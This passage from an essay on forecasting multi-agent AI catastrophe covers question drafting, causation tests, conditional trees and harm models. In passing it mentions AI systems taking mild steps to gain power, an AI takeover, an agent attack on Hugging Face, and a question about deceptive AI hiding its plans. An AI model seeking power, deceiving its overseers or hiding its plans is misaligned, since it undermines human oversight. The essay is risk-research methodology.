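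Reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict another team's median, could be particularly unhelpful to someone with unusual knowledge. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. But if the fact comes from research on cascades and each member has a 1% chance of knowing it, the team misses it 61% of the time. A specialist who expects the other team to miss the fact has a reason to leave it out when predicting that team's median.

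The method's large advantage for multi-agent risk is that it can score questions about what would happen under different conditions. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to predict American COVID-19 deaths, first as things stood and then with each of several policies imposed immediately. Each policy's estimated effect was the difference between the forecasts with and without it.

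Organisers could do the same with AI catastrophe, asking for its probability as things stand and its probability if governments immediately stopped AI agents from affecting each other. In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, the answers would be 10% and 5.7%. The difference, 4.3 percentage points, is the probability of multi-agent catastrophe under the necessity definition, and nobody would have to investigate anything to score it. It would be a net figure, though, because separation might also cause some catastrophes by preventing agents from catching each other's mistakes.

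An ordinary conditional question would not measure this effect. Governments might separate agents only after alarming failures, so catastrophes could be more common in futures with such a rule even if the rule helped. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying.

### Causes and dates

Organisers who want to resolve a question by real events need a test of causation. In the 2022 tournament's test for extinction, AI counted as the cause if the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without its substantial involvement during the previous year. A multi-agent question also needs a test of whether the disaster would have happened if the agents had not affected each other.

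The second test requires more evidence. Investigators may learn from public sources that AI agents were running a power grid. To learn whether one agent's action led to another's, they need records from every agent's owner, and some owners may withhold them for fear of lawsuits. METR could study the attack on Hugging Face from transcripts because all the agents ran in one company's tests.

Even ordinary investigations take time. American regulators published their main account of the May 2010 stock market crash nearly five months afterwards. The joint inquiry into the August 2003 blackout took almost eight months to produce its final report, and the commission on the financial crisis reported more than two years after Lehman Brothers failed. The conclusions can also change. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader with market manipulation that the regulators' account had not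 mentioned, and said it had contributed to the 2010 crash.

Slow failures may have no date. In Critch's forecast of an automated economy, extinction becomes unavoidable some years before the last people die, but no one could observe when that happens. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question about a comparable decline, in which the world economy grows enormously while people's lives get worse. Their criteria include a doubling of world output within two years and a fall of at least 30% in Europeans' reported well-being. These criteria are measurable and would date the decline, but none of them mentions AI. Adding a condition that interactions between AI agents caused the decline would bring back the problem of proving the cause.

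The team wrote no criteria for another expert's idea, a "runaway capitalism model of human development". They also wrote none for an idea about AI systems that commonly take mild steps to gain power, so the unfinished questions weren't only about collective failures.

### Drafting a multi-agent question

Suppose a platform considers this question:

*By the end of 2028, will an official investigation find that interaction among AI agents run by at least three organisations was necessary to an event costing over $1 billion?*

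The question has an event, a deadline and a source, but people could dispute nearly every phrase in it. The deadline applies to the finding, so a disaster in November 2028 would almost certainly resolve as "no", however obvious its cause, because the report would come too late. A revised question should set one deadline for the event and a later one for the report.

"Official investigation" could mean a regulator's report, a parliamentary inquiry, a court judgment or a company's review of its own systems. The reports on Hugging Face by METR and OpenAI would probably not qualify, although they contain much of the relevant evidence. Investigators also rarely call a cause "necessary". They are more likely to write that something "contributed to" a loss, and forecasters on both sides would then claim to have been right. A small panel of judges could instead read the facts in the report and decide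 what would have happened without the interaction.

The word "interaction" is unclear because agents can affect each other without exchanging messages, as when trading agents react to prices that other agents have moved. But a thousand agents that fail together after the same faulty update may not have affected each other. The term "AI agents" is also unclear. The selling program in the 2010 crash acted over many steps without human direction, but few people today would call its fixed rule AI.

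The developer, the cloud company that owns the computers, and the customer who gave the agent its task could each claim, or deny, that they "run" it. Requiring three organisations also rules out a clash between two banks or two armies, which a minimum of two would include. A minimum of two would still leave out disasters inside a single company, which the working definition includes, but the judges would not have to decide whether copies of one model are separate agents.

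The cost is also open to dispute. The question doesn't specify whether to count paper losses that soon disappear, as most did after the 2010 crash. And if a faulty agent causes $600 million of damage by itself and other agents' reactions add $500 million, the interaction was necessary for the loss to pass $1 billion but not for the event itself.

A revised version might read as follows:

*Will an event that begins before 1 January 2029 meet all these conditions by 31 December 2031?*

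1. *It caused at least $1 billion of losses, in 2026 dollars, that remained 30 days later. If estimates differ, the central estimate in the report described below decides.*
2. *AI agents working for at least two organisations without a common owner affected each other's actions, through messages or through a shared system such as a market. An AI agent is a program in which a machine-learning model chooses a series of actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. An agent works for the organisation that set its task.*
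3. *A government agency, legislature or court has published a report on the event. From the facts in it, at least four of five judges, whom the platform named in advance, conclude that the losses would probably have stayed below $1 billion if the agents had not affected each other.*

*If no such report appears in time, the answer is "no".*

This version is harder to misread but much longer, and forecasters now have to predict the behaviour of officials and judges as well as AI agents. Suppose a forecaster gives such an event a 10% chance. If it happens, she sees a 60% chance of a public report in time, a 50% chance of enough detail about the agents, and a 70% chance of agreement among four judges. Multiplying all four probabilities gives a 2.1% chance that the question resolves "yes". If it resolves "no", the chance that the event happened is still (10 − 2.1)/(100 − 2.1), or about 8%.

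A question would miss fewer events if it counted them by default and required evidence to exclude them. McCaslin and colleagues took this approach in a question about an AI accident that kills 100 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The accident counts unless later analyses can attribute it entirely to human error or malice. A multi-agent question could likewise count every large loss in which two organisations' agents affected each other, unless investigators showed that the loss would have happened without that interaction. But once most large companies use agents, this rule would count many ordinary failures in which the agents played only a minor part.

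### Conditional trees

Researchers can look for earlier events that would change a forecast for 2100 instead of scoring that forecast directly. McCaslin and colleagues call their version a conditional tree. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, such as 2030, and would greatly change that probability. The interviewee then gave the new probability and usually repeated the exercise for later dates.

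A simple calculation shows how much an indicator can tell a forecaster. Suppose she gives multi-agent catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2%. The indicator is a $1 billion loss from interacting agents by the end of 2028, which she thinks has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her forecast to 8%. Her forecast if it doesn't happen follows from the other three numbers:

(0.02 − 0.10 × 0.08) / 0.90 = 1.33%.

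So there is a 10% chance that she moves up by 6 percentage points and a 90% chance that she moves down by about 0.67. The expected size of the shift is 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.2 percentage points.

The same arithmetic reveals impossible answers. If she had said she would raise her forecast to 30%, the futures with the indicator would contribute 0.10 × 30%, or 3%, which is more than her total of 2%. McCaslin and colleagues found that participants often made this mistake at first, and the survey software asked them to revise their answers.

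The study measured an indicator's value by how much knowing its outcome should improve a forecaster's logarithmic score, as a percentage of the improvement from knowing the final answer. By this measure, even a very good indicator leaves most of the uncertainty in place. The invented indicator scores about 6.6%, close to the 6.34% that superforecasters gave the best question in the study, which concerned AI systems unintentionally killing over a million people by 2050, followed by a weak global response.

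Resolution problems reduce the indicator's value further, because officials and judges may not confirm an event that happened. If the forecaster can learn about the loss only through the revised question, the chance of a "yes" is 2.1% instead of 10%. A "yes" would still raise her forecast to 8%, but a "no" would lower it only to 1.87%. The expected shift is about 0.25 percentage points, which means the indicator loses nearly four-fifths of its value.

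Several less strict questions might therefore work better than a single strict one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends clusters of questions that together show which future is becoming more likely. For interacting agents, a cluster could cover how many payments agents make to each other, whether any regulator requires a way to disconnect them, and whether an official report names their interaction as a contributing cause of a loss above $10 million. Forecasters would get answers sooner, and the first two questions wouldn't require anyone to establish a cause.

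The evidence for conditional trees is promising but limited. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. But only seven or eight superforecasters rated the questions, so one extreme answer could dominate an average. They were also predicting how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve. The public can now forecast some of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that closes in July 2100.

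### Models that add up the harm

Quantitative risk models avoid the wait by calculating expected harm from estimates of the factors that determine it. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. The models divide attacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each successful attack does.

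None of these four quantities represents interaction among AI agents. An expert who imagines criminals using teams of agents might raise the chance of success, but the estimate would not show how much of the increase came from the teamwork. Reid and colleagues do cover interaction, describing six ways in which groups of agents fail, such as spreading each other's errors or agreeing too readily, but they leave out severity.

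Adding interaction to a harm model would be mathematically simple. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If each successful attack also causes, on average, R further ones of the same size through connections between agents, the total is $10 million/(1 − R), as in the earlier cascade model, or $20 million when R is 0.5 and $100 million when R is 0.9. But the modellers would need a value for R, and there are no current data from which to get one.

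### The same problems for misalignment

Most of these obstacles also hinder forecasts of misalignment. Organisers would have to wait just as long to score a forecast of an AI takeover in 2100 as one of a multi-agent catastrophe that year. Questions about misaligned AI also need disputed judgements. McCaslin and colleagues' question about deceptive AI, for example, can depend on whether a panel thinks a system was hiding its plans. But a single company can examine its own model, and its published report would count as proof for that question. A question about agents with different owners has no equally convenient source, which probably makes it somewhat less attractive to tournaments and platforms.

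The difficulty of writing resolvable questions can't explain why probabilities for multi-agent AI catastrophe are also rare in essays and surveys, where nobody scores the answers. Ord, Carlsmith and Critch all published their probabilities without resolution criteria.

McCaslin and colleagues' interviews are more direct evidence that scoring isn't the main obstacle. The experts only had to name events that would worry them, and other people wrote the criteria. None of the 75 resulting questions makes interaction among AI systems a condition. One mentions a "multipolar result", but it concerns an arms race between countries or companies. Fifteen of the 21 experts named warning signs related to alignment. For these experts, multi-agent catastrophe had been left out before anyone tried to write a question about it. A different group might have named other dangers, because the researchers found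 their experts mainly through their funders and their own contacts, and most worked on AI risk.
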